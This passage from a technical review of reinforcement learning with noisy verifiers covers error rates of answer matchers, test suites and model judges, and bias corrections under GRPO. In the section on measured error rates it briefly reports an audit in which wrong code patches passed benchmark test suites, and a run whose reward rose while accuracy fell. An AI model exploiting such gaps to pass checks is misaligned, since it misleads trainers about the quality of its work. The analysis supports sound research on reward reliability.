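E[r̂ | r∗] = (ρ+ − ρ̂+)/Ĵ + (J/Ĵ) · r∗.

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term and leaves the true reward multiplied by J/Ĵ. If the true rates are ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3 but the estimates are 0.15 and 0.35, Ĵ is 0.5 instead of 0.6. Correct responses then earn 1.1 on average and incorrect ones −0.1, so the gap is 1.2 instead of 1. Under Dr. GRPO, the reward part of the update points in the right direction on average but is 20% too large, much as if the learning rate were too high. Any KL penalty also becomes weaker relative to the reward.

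Only the sum of the two estimated rates affects this scale. Overestimating one and underestimating the other by the same amount does no harm.

El Mansouri and colleagues derive how many examples are enough to keep Ĵ within a relative error δ of J. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits how far an estimated rate can stray. With m independent examples, the estimate misses the true rate by t or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mt²). There are two rates, so the chance that either misses by that much is at most 4·exp(−2mt²). If neither does, Ĵ is within 2t of J. Setting 2t = δJ and allowing a failure probability of η gives

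m ≥ 2·ln(4/η) / (δ²J²),

where m is the number of examples in each class, correct and incorrect. For a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, δ is 0.1 and η is 0.05, so the bound is about 876/J². That comes to about 2,400 examples per class at J = 0.6 and about 88,000 at J = 0.1.

The bound is conservative because it covers the worst case for any pair of rates. Under the usual normal approximation, measuring the poor verifier (ρ+ = 0.4, ρ− = 0.5) still takes about 19,000 examples per class, compared with about 320 for the good one (ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.3).

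El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that their calibration set, drawn from the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), had 747 examples per class. With that many, the bound guarantees a relative error of at most 18.4% for one of their maths reward models and 23.5% for the other. However, their published rates suggest a smaller sample, because 0.3235 and 0.2157 match 33 and 22 out of 102 but no whole number out of 747. For their code reward model, J is only 0.237, so the bound allows a relative error of up to 59% if they split its 4,450 training problems in the same way.

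When J is close to zero, a modest error in the estimate can badly distort the updates. If the true J is 0.1, an estimate of 0.02 makes the updates five times too large, and a negative estimate reverses them, so training rewards wrong answers.

All these calculations assume independent examples, but responses to the same prompt are not independent. In 24,998 groups of eight responses, Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors within a group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight such responses carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. A calibration set of 2,400 responses from 300 prompts would carry as much information as about 510 independent responses. Xin notes that the correlation may partly reflect how hard each prompt is, but the loss of information is the same whatever the cause. Labeling one response from each of many prompts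 is therefore better than labeling many responses from a few.

Using a single pair of rates for all prompts also distorts the scale of the corrected reward. Suppose a matcher has J = 0.95 on prompts with whole-number answers and J = 0.5 on prompts whose answers are sets, and the trainer uses an overall value of 0.8. The corrected reward is then 19% too large on the first kind of prompt and 37% too small on the second, so the policy learns less from the second kind. If J is negative for some prompts, the update on them still points in the wrong direction.

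With three or more reward levels, a wrong estimate of the error rates can change the rewards' relative sizes as well as their scale. Take again the judge who gives 0 points to 60% of the responses worth 2. If the trainer believes the figure is 20%, the surrogate for an observed 2 is 2/0.8 = 2.5, and the responses worth 2 earn 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on average, so the policy would have no reason to prefer them to responses worth 1.

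### Appeals

A calibration set gives the error rates at one moment. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false negative rate throughout training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based matcher rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10% of the rejected answers. This estimate is enough for Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which requires only the false negative rate.

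The number of successful appeals has to be converted into a rate. Suppose a matcher accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and rejects 600, and the second verifier rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and finds 9 of them correct. That is 15%, which implies about 90 false negatives among the 600 rejections. If the matcher never accepts a wrong answer, there are 490 correct responses in all, and ρ− is 90/490, or about 18%. In general, if a matcher accepts A responses and rejects R, and a share a of the rejected ones are correct, then

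ρ− = aR / (A + aR).

It's easy to confuse a, the share of rejected responses that are correct, with ρ−, the share of correct responses that are rejected. *TinyV* gives a false negative figure of over 38% for a large maths dataset, and Gupta and Joshi explain that this is the first of these. If the matcher accepted as many responses as it rejected, an a of 38.5% would mean a ρ− of about 28%. If it accepted four times as many as it rejected, ρ− would be about 9%.

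Sixty appeals are also too few for a precise estimate. The 15% in the example has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a trainer would need to average the estimate over many steps.

A larger problem is that the second verifier makes mistakes too. Call its false positive rate f and its false negative rate g, both measured on the answers it rechecks. The share of appeals that it grants is

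u = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f.

In the example, with a = 0.15 and both of the second verifier's error rates at 10%, it grants 22% of appeals, and the estimate of ρ− rises from 18% to 25%. The bias is worst on hard problems, where nearly all rejected answers are wrong. Suppose a matcher makes no errors and rejects 900 of 1,000 responses. A second verifier with a 10% false positive rate would grant 90 appeals, and the estimated ρ− would be 90/190, or 47%, even though the true rate is zero.

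The trainer can remove this bias by solving for a, which gives a = (u − f)/(1 − f − g). This formula has the same form as the surrogate reward and requires the second verifier's error rates. The trainer has to estimate those from a labelled sample of rejected answers, because a verifier that does well on typical answers may do worse on the oddly written ones that a matcher rejects. Appeals therefore still require some labelling, though less than before.

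Rechecking only rejections also doesn't measure false positives, which matter little for a strict matcher but a great deal for a test suite or a judge. A trainer could recheck a sample of acceptances in the same way, but this requires a second verifier that can catch the mistakes the first one misses.

### What the measurements show

The table lists published error rates. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, MBPP a set of short Python tasks, and APPS a set of competitive programming problems. A dash marks a missing figure.

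| Type | Verifier | Test set | ρ+ | ρ− | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Answer matcher | Rule-based checkers | Maths benchmarks | – | 7–14% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Answer matcher | Rule-based checkers | General science questions | – | 42–65% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Test suite | Original MBPP tests | Programs that extended tests reject | 15.3% | – | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in Gupta and Joshi |
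| Model judge | Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues, in Gupta and Joshi |
| Model judge | Weak judge with a rubric | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Model judge | Weak judge with a rubric | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Reward model | AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K, half corrupted | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
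| Reward model | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K, half corrupted | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Reward model | RM-Mistral-7B | APPS, half corrupted | 53% | 23.3% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On maths, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. They do much worse on general science, where they reject around half of the correct answers.

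Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong code, because a finite set of tests can miss a bug. The MBPP figure relies on the extended tests to decide which responses are wrong, but on inspection only about half of the apparent false positives were really wrong, so the true rate is probably lower. Other figures for test suites count tasks instead of responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker, given several attempts, found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. That figure measures how many of the suites have an exploitable gap, not how often a policy would produce a wrong patch that passes. Tests can also err in the other direction. In the same audit, 61.9% of the replacement tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

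Judges and reward models do not all err in the same direction, so knowing that a verifier is a language model is not enough to predict whether it will accept too many wrong answers or reject too many correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM almost never accepts a corrupted solution but rejects two fifths of the correct ones, while RM-Mistral-7B accepts more than half of the buggy programs.

Even verifiers of the same type can have very different error rates. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four answer matchers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. Each rewrite kept the mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection was a false negative and nobody had to label the results.

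| Matcher | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% |
| Three-stage checker (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. Spacing and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default setting's failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection.

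The three-stage checker accepted every equivalent answer for which it returned a verdict. On the other 12.7%, it crashed or otherwise failed to return one. If the training code gives no reward in such cases, they act as false negatives in training, but the fix is to change the parser rather than the comparison.

Xin also tested the matchers on wrong answers that were off by one. Three of them rejected every such answer. The three-stage checker allows a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected all of these answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate of 16.0% therefore depends entirely on the share of correct answers in the test set that are 10,000 or more.

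The rewrites are not a sample of what models write, so a score of 53.8% does not mean that ρ− is 46% in training. Xin's other study suggests that matchers often differ much less on real responses. In that study, a different set of four matchers scored the 24,998 groups from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The strictest accepted 24.7% of the responses and the most lenient accepted 26.3%. Switching matchers changed the sign of at least one response's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Most of the answers were in a standard format that all four matchers could parse. A policy with less regular formatting would expose more of the differences that the audit found.

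### How the rates drift

The same verifier can have different error rates on different models' responses. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false positive rate was therefore 32% on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 83% on Qwen3-32B's. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's solutions would be at most 0.17.

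False negatives depended more on the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in this work rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. One reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer may be wrong on hard problems. ρ− can therefore rise during training as the policy solves harder problems, even if the judge's error rate on each problem stays the same. For example, if a policy's correct answers all come from the easiest quarter at first, and later half come from the easiest and half from the hardest, ρ− rises from 0.6% to about 25%.

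Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, not one model at several points in training, and most RLVR verifiers have an answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat drift in verifiers with a key as a hypothesis. It has some support from a finding, cited by Xin, that rule-based matchers reject correct answers from stronger models more often because those models write them in more varied formats. Training can also reduce these rejections, as when a policy learns to avoid unreduced fractions, so a trainer can't assume that either error rate will rise or fall.

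Most measurements made during training are of rewards that lack a trusted answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the majority answer in each group as the key. Over roughly 260 steps, the accuracy of these rewards dropped from about 80% to 48%, yet the average reward went on rising.

A verifier's acceptance rate can show some changes in its error rates without new labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1, which on average accepts 30% of responses if all are wrong and 90% if all are right. If it starts to accept 95% of a large batch, at least one of the error rates must have changed. An acceptance rate between 30% and 90% doesn't show whether they have changed, because a better policy and a more easily fooled judge both raise it. Someone has to label a fresh sample of the policy's responses to tell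 which happened. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, but a trainer who corrects rewards during training needs to measure them more often.

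## Applying the correction inside group-based training of language models

The surrogate reward suits learners that use each reward unchanged. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which together undo the correction.

### Why GRPO cancels the surrogate

Suppose the verifier with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, and therefore J = 0.6, accepts three responses in a group of eight.

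| | Raw reward | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted response | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rejected response | 0 | −0.167 |
| Group mean | 0.375 | 0.458 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.484 | 0.807 |
| GRPO advantage, accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| GRPO advantage, rejected | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Dr. GRPO advantage, accepted | +0.625 | +1.042 |
| Dr. GRPO advantage, rejected | −0.375 | −0.625 |

The surrogate changes the rewards, the mean and the standard deviation, but not the GRPO advantages. The same happens with any linear change of the reward. If the new reward is a·r̃ + b, the group mean becomes a·m + b and the standard deviation becomes |a|·s, so the advantage is

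(a·r̃ + b − a·m − b) / (|a|·s) = sign(a) · (r̃ − m)/s.

The constant b cancels, and only the sign of a affects the advantages. For the surrogate, a is 1/J, so the correction changes GRPO only when J is negative, in which case it reverses every advantage. El Mansouri and colleagues point out this cancellation before proposing their own method. When J is positive, a GRPO run with surrogate rewards and the ordinary standard deviation is equivalent to an uncorrected run, and any difference in accuracy between the two comes from chance or implementation details.

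Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor 1/J survives there. The corrected advantage is the raw one divided by J.

The cancellation also depends on having only two verdicts. With three reward levels, the surrogate is usually not a linear function of the observed reward. For the judge who gives 0 points to 60% of the responses worth 2, observed scores of 0, 1 and 2 have surrogate values of 0, 1 and 5. In a group with one observed score of each kind, the raw GRPO advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, while the corrected ones are −0.93, −0.46 and +1.39. Training with the correction therefore discourages the response that scored 1, whereas training on the raw scores would neither encourage nor discourage it.

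### Replacing the divisor

For two verdicts, El Mansouri and colleagues keep the surrogate but divide by something else. They want the standard deviation that the true rewards would have, which they call σ. Its square is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. The surrogate rewards vary more than that, because the verifier's errors add variance of their own:

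Var(r̂) = p(1 − p) + [p·ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)·ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J².

The trainer doesn't know p, but the group's mean surrogate reward, r̄, is an unbiased estimate of it. Putting r̄ in place of p and moving the error term to the other side gives an estimate of the true variance:

Z = V − [r̄·ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − r̄)·ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J².

V is the sample variance of the surrogate rewards, with n − 1 in the denominator for a group of n. In the group of eight, V is 0.744 and the errors contribute 0.403, leaving Z = 0.341. Dividing by √Z, or 0.584, gives advantages of +1.78 and −1.07.

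Once the error rates have been estimated on a calibration set, the trainer replaces each verdict with its surrogate in every training step, subtracts the group mean, and divides by M. M is 1 for Dr. GRPO and √max(Z, ε) for GRPO, where ε is a small positive number.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, without the correction, errors multiply the average Dr. GRPO update by J and the average GRPO update by

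α = J·σ/σ̃,

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. For Dr. GRPO, the correction removes the factor J exactly. For GRPO, it replaces α with σ/√Z, which approaches 1 as the group grows.

Unlike J, α depends on how often the policy solves the prompt. The reason is that σ shrinks toward zero when nearly all responses are correct or nearly all are incorrect, while σ̃ does not, since the verifier's errors keep the verdicts mixed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives each prompt a weight of 1/σ relative to Dr. GRPO. With errors, the weight becomes J/σ̃. These are the values for the same verifier:

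| Share of responses correct | GRPO weight without errors, 1/σ | GRPO weight with errors, J/σ̃ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.78 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.45 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.28 | 0.28 |

Without errors, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets 2.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. With errors, the ratio falls to 1.5. So the errors not only shrink GRPO's update but also shift weight from very easy and very hard prompts toward those in between, and the new divisor reverses this shift.

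It is less clear whether shifting the weight back is desirable. Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO to remove this extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts, so noise moves GRPO part of the way toward a method that many trainers prefer. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many ways of weighting prompts by difficulty and found that concentrating on prompts with solve rates between 25% and 40% most improved the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Error-free GRPO doesn't concentrate on that range, so matching its weights won't necessarily improve training.

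### When the variance estimate is negative

Z is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, but in a small group it can be far from it. In the group of eight, Z was 0.341, although the variance of a reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.25. Z can also be negative, which is why the algorithm needs ε.

For two verdicts, the formula for Z simplifies to

Z = r̄(1 − r̄) + m(1 − m) / ((n − 1)·J²),

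where m is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The first term is negative whenever r̄ is above 1 or below 0. That happens when the verifier accepts more of the group than it would on average if every response were correct, or less than if every response were incorrect. These are the results for a group of eight:

| Responses accepted | Mean surrogate reward, r̄ | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.083 |
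| 2 | 0.25 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.341 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.202 |
| 6 | 1.08 | −0.016 |
| 7 | 1.29 | −0.333 |

Negative estimates are common on easy prompts. If the policy always solves a prompt, this verifier accepts six or seven of eight responses in 49% of groups. With an error-free verifier, GRPO would give every response to such a prompt an advantage of zero, but the corrected version divides by √ε in these groups. With ε = 0.01, for example, the two wrongly rejected responses in a group with six acceptances each receive an advantage of −12.5, compared with −1.73 under plain GRPO. If the errors are random, the resulting updates cancel over many groups, but they may be the largest in the batch, and they come from prompts the policy already solves.

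A larger ε limits the damage but also weakens the method. At ε = 0.25, M is at least 0.5 and rarely much higher, so the result is close to corrected Dr. GRPO with the advantages doubled.

The new divisor also makes the correction more sensitive to mistakes in the estimated rates. Under Dr. GRPO only their sum matters, but under GRPO each rate matters separately because r̄ depends on ρ+. Suppose the trainer estimates both rates at 0.2 when they are really 0.1 and 0.3. J is still 0.6, but Z for a group with one acceptance falls from 0.083 to −0.097. The algorithm then divides by √ε and gives a very large advantage to the accepted response, which is often a false positive on a hard prompt.

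### Backward and forward correction

Cai and colleagues built two corrections into a GRPO-based training pipeline. Backward correction changes the reward after the verifier scores a response and before the trainer compares that reward with the others in its group, so it has no effect if the trainer then divides by the group's standard deviation. Forward correction acts later, on the multipliers in the policy-gradient update.

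According to Cai and colleagues, forward correction makes the average update point in the same direction as the error-free one and requires only the false negative rate. A pair of multipliers with both properties follows from requiring that correct responses receive a multiplier of zero on average. Let w₁ be the multiplier for an accepted response and w₀ the multiplier for a rejected one. The requirement is

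(1 − ρ−)·w₁ + ρ−·w₀ = 0.

The false positive rate doesn't appear, because the verifier can't make a false positive on a correct response. Setting the gap between the two multipliers to 1 gives

w₁ = ρ− and w₀ = −(1 − ρ−).

The average multiplier for an incorrect response is then

ρ+·ρ− − (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) = −J.

With the example verifier, accepted responses receive 0.3 and rejected ones −0.7. The averages are:

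- correct response: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0
- incorrect response: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

The average multiplier is therefore higher by J for a correct response than for an incorrect one, just as with the raw reward. Adding a constant to every multiplier doesn't change the average update, so it is J times the error-free one. Forward correction recovers the direction of the error-free update but not its length, because the corrected update is scaled by J, which depends on ρ+.

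The backward surrogate reverses this requirement by setting the average for incorrect responses to zero, which involves only ρ+. It then uses ρ− to scale the average for correct responses to 1.

The forward multipliers also equal r̃ − (1 − ρ−), which is the raw reward minus a constant baseline. The baseline, 1 − ρ−, is the average reward that the verifier gives to a correct response. If a trainer used the multipliers as rewards and then subtracted the group mean, the baseline would cancel. In the group of eight, the multipliers of 0.3 and −0.7 would become +0.625 and −0.375, the ordinary Dr. GRPO advantages.

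This particular pair of multipliers has little effect on the direction of the average update. Under random errors, any fixed pair gives an average update of J·(w₁ − w₀) times the error-free one. The direction is right as long as J is positive and accepted responses receive the larger multiplier, even if the trainer knows neither error rate. If J is negative, forward correction trains the policy toward wrong answers, and the trainer often can't detect this from the false negative rate alone. Backward correction with accurate rates would reverse the sign of the update.

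### What a different baseline changes

Decugis and colleagues describe a family of advantages of the form c(p)·(r − b), where p is the share of responses to a prompt that succeed. The weight c determines how much each prompt counts, and the baseline b determines how the update balances encouraging accepted responses against discouraging rejected ones. Backward correction under Dr. GRPO multiplies c by 1/J on every prompt, while El Mansouri and colleagues' divisor for GRPO scales c by a factor that varies across prompts. Forward correction changes b but not c.

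A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual updates noisier. If accepted and rejected responses move the model about equally strongly, the best baseline for a prompt is its average observed reward. Dr. GRPO estimates this average from the group, while forward correction uses 1 − ρ− for every prompt. With the example verifier, the forward baseline is 0.7. On a prompt the policy solves 95% of the time, the average observed reward is 0.67, so the forward baseline is nearly the best one. On a prompt it solves 5% of the time, the average is 0.13, and the mean squared multiplier is 3.9 times as large as with the best baseline.

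Dr. GRPO and the forward multipliers also differ on groups with unanimous verdicts. When the verifier rejects all eight responses, Dr. GRPO makes no update from the group, whereas the forward multipliers push each response down by 0.7. These pushes average out over many groups, but they move the policy in any single step.

The forward multipliers have a further effect that depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns the computed update into a change in the model's parameters. They average −J(1 − p), so on balance they lower the probability of sampled responses whenever the policy makes mistakes. Lowering the probability of the tokens in a response raises the probability of other tokens, including ones that the policy almost never produces. Decugis and colleagues argue that this side effect is negligible with plain gradient descent, because the push on a rare token is proportional to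 its tiny probability. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's changes, so it can turn these tiny pushes into steps of ordinary size. The policy's output distribution then becomes flatter, which means that its entropy rises.

Decugis and colleagues tested this by strengthening or weakening the penalty on failed responses. Stronger penalties raised entropy and weaker ones lowered it. Some extra entropy can help a policy that has settled on a few solutions, but too much can stop it from learning. Their 7-billion-parameter model did best when the total downward push was two to three times the upward push, while their 32-billion-parameter model did best at about 1.25 times. With the example verifier, the forward multipliers make the downward push 3.5 times the upward push on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and nearly 16 times on one that it solves 5% of the time.

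The imbalance is greatest when the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Then ρ− is zero, accepted responses receive a multiplier of zero, and the policy learns only from rejections. A forward-corrected run could therefore behave quite differently from an uncorrected one, even though both have the same average update. If the corrected run does better, the extra entropy may be the cause. Comparing it with an uncorrected run that uses a different constant baseline would help test this.

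### When a change of scale matters

Backward correction under Dr. GRPO divides the whole reward part of the update by J when all prompts share one pair of rates. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction in Cai and colleagues' work as effectively a change in learning rate. The formulas support this description for random errors but also imply some exceptions. The cases below are deduced from the formulas, not from experiments.

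**A fixed KL penalty.** A KL penalty doesn't shrink when errors weaken the reward signal, so the balance between the two shifts toward the penalty. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, give the policy that maximises the average reward minus γ times the KL divergence from the starting model:

π∗(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/γ).

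Here π_ref is the starting model and y is a response. With random errors, the average observed reward replaces r(y). This average is a constant plus J·r∗(y), and the constant cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. The exponent for a correct response is therefore J/γ instead of 1/γ, as if the penalty coefficient were γ/J. At J = 0.6, the penalty is effectively two thirds stronger.

Dividing the reward by J restores the intended balance between reward and penalty, as does lowering the penalty coefficient from γ to Jγ. Raising the learning rate does not, because it scales both terms. The correction changes the policy that training moves toward, not just the speed of training. Training without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues do, leaves no balance to restore.

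**Gradient clipping.** Many training programs shrink any update whose length exceeds a threshold down to that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and J is 0.6. The correction lengthens an update of 0.5 to 0.83, a gain of two thirds. It lengthens an update of 0.9 to 1.5, but clipping cuts that to 1, so the gain is only 11%. An update of 2 is clipped to 1 with or without the correction. The correction therefore lengthens only the updates that were below the threshold. Multiplying the threshold by J and leaving the updates uncorrected would have the same effect, apart from an overall change of scale.

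**Error rates that differ between prompts.** With the matcher that has J = 0.95 on whole-number answers and J = 0.5 on sets, using a single overall J leaves the policy learning too little from prompts about sets. Dividing each reward by the J for that prompt corrects this. It changes the direction of the combined update, which adjusting the learning rate cannot do.

Dividing by J makes updates noisier, especially for the prompts that the verifier judges worst. Dividing by 0.5 multiplies the variance of those updates by four, while dividing by 0.95 multiplies it by only 1.1. The trainer also needs a separate estimate of J, and so a separate labelled sample, for each kind of prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues leave estimating such rates to future work. Even with the right ρ− for each prompt, forward correction still leaves each prompt's average update multiplied by its own J, so prompts with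 different values of J are weighted unequally.

**Adaptive optimisers.** Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It sets the step size by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. If the correction multiplies every gradient by 1/J, both the first average and the square root grow by the same factor, which cancels. For instance, an average gradient of 0.03 with a typical size of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.3. At J = 0.6, the correction raises the two values to 0.05 and 0.167, and the ratio is still 0.3. Adam therefore removes the constant factor from the whole update, roughly as GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes it from each group.

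Wang and colleagues note in their momentum study that RLVR commonly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, though they also cite experiments in which plain gradient descent did as well or better. AdamW differs from Adam mainly in that it shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The size of the gradients doesn't affect this shrinkage, so the cancellation holds for AdamW too.

Some effects of the correction remain under an adaptive optimiser. The correction alters the gradient's direction when it changes the balance between the reward and a KL penalty, or when each prompt has its own J. Clipping before the optimiser step changes the size of some gradients relative to others. A new estimate of J during training has a temporary effect, because the optimiser's running averages take time to adjust. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the gradients immediately grow by 20%, and the steps are larger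 than usual until the average of the squared gradients adjusts.

With a single pair of rates, Dr. GRPO, Adam and no KL penalty, backward correction should therefore leave training almost unchanged unless clipping takes effect. El Mansouri and colleagues' algorithm includes a KL penalty, so their correction can change the result by weakening the penalty relative to the reward. To measure how much of any improvement comes from this change, one could train without the correction and multiply both the KL coefficient and the clipping threshold by J. Under Adam, this run should match the corrected one almost exactly.

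## What random errors cost, and whether false positives cost more than false negatives

If correcting random errors often just rescales the update, a trainer could instead leave the errors alone and train for longer. This works only if the errors slow training without changing where it ends, which Rad and colleagues argue is the case as long as J is positive.

### How the share of wrong answers changes

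Their argument uses a simplified model of GRPO. They sort the possible responses to a prompt into a few recurring lines of reasoning, which they call *modes*, and each mode is either good or bad. Let x be the share of responses that are wrong. (Rad and colleagues write p for this share, but here p remains the share of correct responses, so x = 1 − p.)

With one good mode and one bad one, a single parameter controls x. The speed at which x changes depends on three things:

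- **The advantage gap.** The average advantage of correct responses is J/σ̃ higher than that of incorrect ones, where σ̃ is again the standard deviation of the observed rewards.
- **The mix of responses.** The average update to the parameter is this gap times x(1 − x). The factor is zero when all responses are right or all are wrong, since there is then nothing to compare.
- **The effect on the probability.** A small change in the parameter moves x by x(1 − x) times as much, because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to shift.

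Multiplying these together, with η for the learning rate, gives

dx/dt = −η · (J/σ̃) · x²(1 − x)².

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side, so there are three regimes. If J is positive, x falls toward 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, x has no tendency to move in either direction. If J is negative, x rises toward 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had. But if the policy never solves a prompt, x stays at 1 whatever the value of J, because training can only reinforce correct answers that the policy sometimes produces.

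The full model allows many good and bad modes. When J is positive, the good mode that was most likely at the start displaces the other good modes, while the bad modes become more equally likely as they shrink. Correct solutions lose variety in this way even with a perfect verifier, and errors change only how fast this happens, unless they make J negative.

### Rate, not fate

Rad and colleagues argue that when J is positive, errors slow training but don't change its outcome. They estimate that at J = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps to reach the same point. That is right for a prompt that the policy solves half the time. On other prompts the slowdown is usually greater, because the errors also raise σ̃. If both error rates are 0.25, the formula implies that a prompt solved 5% or 95% of the time improves about four times as slowly as it would without errors.

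The slowdown gets worse late in training. With a perfect verifier, x eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, x shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, because σ̃ stays well above zero. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.3, cutting the share of wrong answers from 1% to 0.1% takes about 16 times as many steps as without errors, by a calculation from these formulas. If the number of steps is fixed, final accuracy would be lower.

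To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the unit tests' results. They did five runs per setting, each with 1,410 steps, 10,239 training problems, groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | ρ+ | ρ− | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
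| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every setting. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly fast for such a small negative value. One possible reason is that responses that ran past the length limit received no reward, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

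Every run with errors finished below the error-free one, but Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to show where the runs would have ended with more training. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether errors change the endpoint.

### Which kind of error costs more

At J = 0.3, the policy did better when all the errors were false negatives (16.0%) than when all were false positives (14.6%). The difference is about eight validation problems, so on its own it is modest evidence. However, the formula for the advantage gap also predicts a difference. The table gives values of J/σ̃ calculated for two verifiers with J = 0.3:

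| Share of responses correct | No errors | Mostly false negatives (ρ+ = 0.1, ρ− = 0.6) | Mostly false positives (ρ+ = 0.6, ρ− = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

False positives harm training more on hard prompts, and false negatives harm it more on easy ones, because GRPO divides by σ̃, the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. σ̃ is largest when the verifier accepts half of the responses. On a hard prompt, a verifier that rejects nearly everything keeps σ̃ small, so the few accepted responses get large advantages. A verifier with many false positives accepts 61.5% of the responses to the same prompt, which makes σ̃ larger and every advantage smaller. False negatives have the same effect on easy prompts.

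The two verifiers in the table mirror each other, so in this model they take equally long to raise a prompt's solve rate from 5% to 95%. The one with false positives is slower at first and catches up later. Qwen2.5-3B began at 12.8% and never got far past 20%, a range where false positives do more damage. In a run that began with mostly solved prompts, false negatives could well do more damage.

Rad and colleagues instead attribute their result to the late phase of training, where x shrinks like 1/t² without false negatives and like 1/t with them. But that difference would favour the verifier with only false positives, which did worse in the experiment. The late phase matters for prompts the policy has nearly mastered, and this policy had few of those.

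Real groups are small, which narrows the difference. The values in the table assume groups so large that their standard deviation equals σ̃. When 5% of responses are correct, the verifier with mostly false negatives rejects every response in a group of eight 38% of the time, and such groups contribute nothing to the update. With Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of a group's update, which accounts for this, the gaps of 0.94 and 0.62 become about 0.69 and 0.57.

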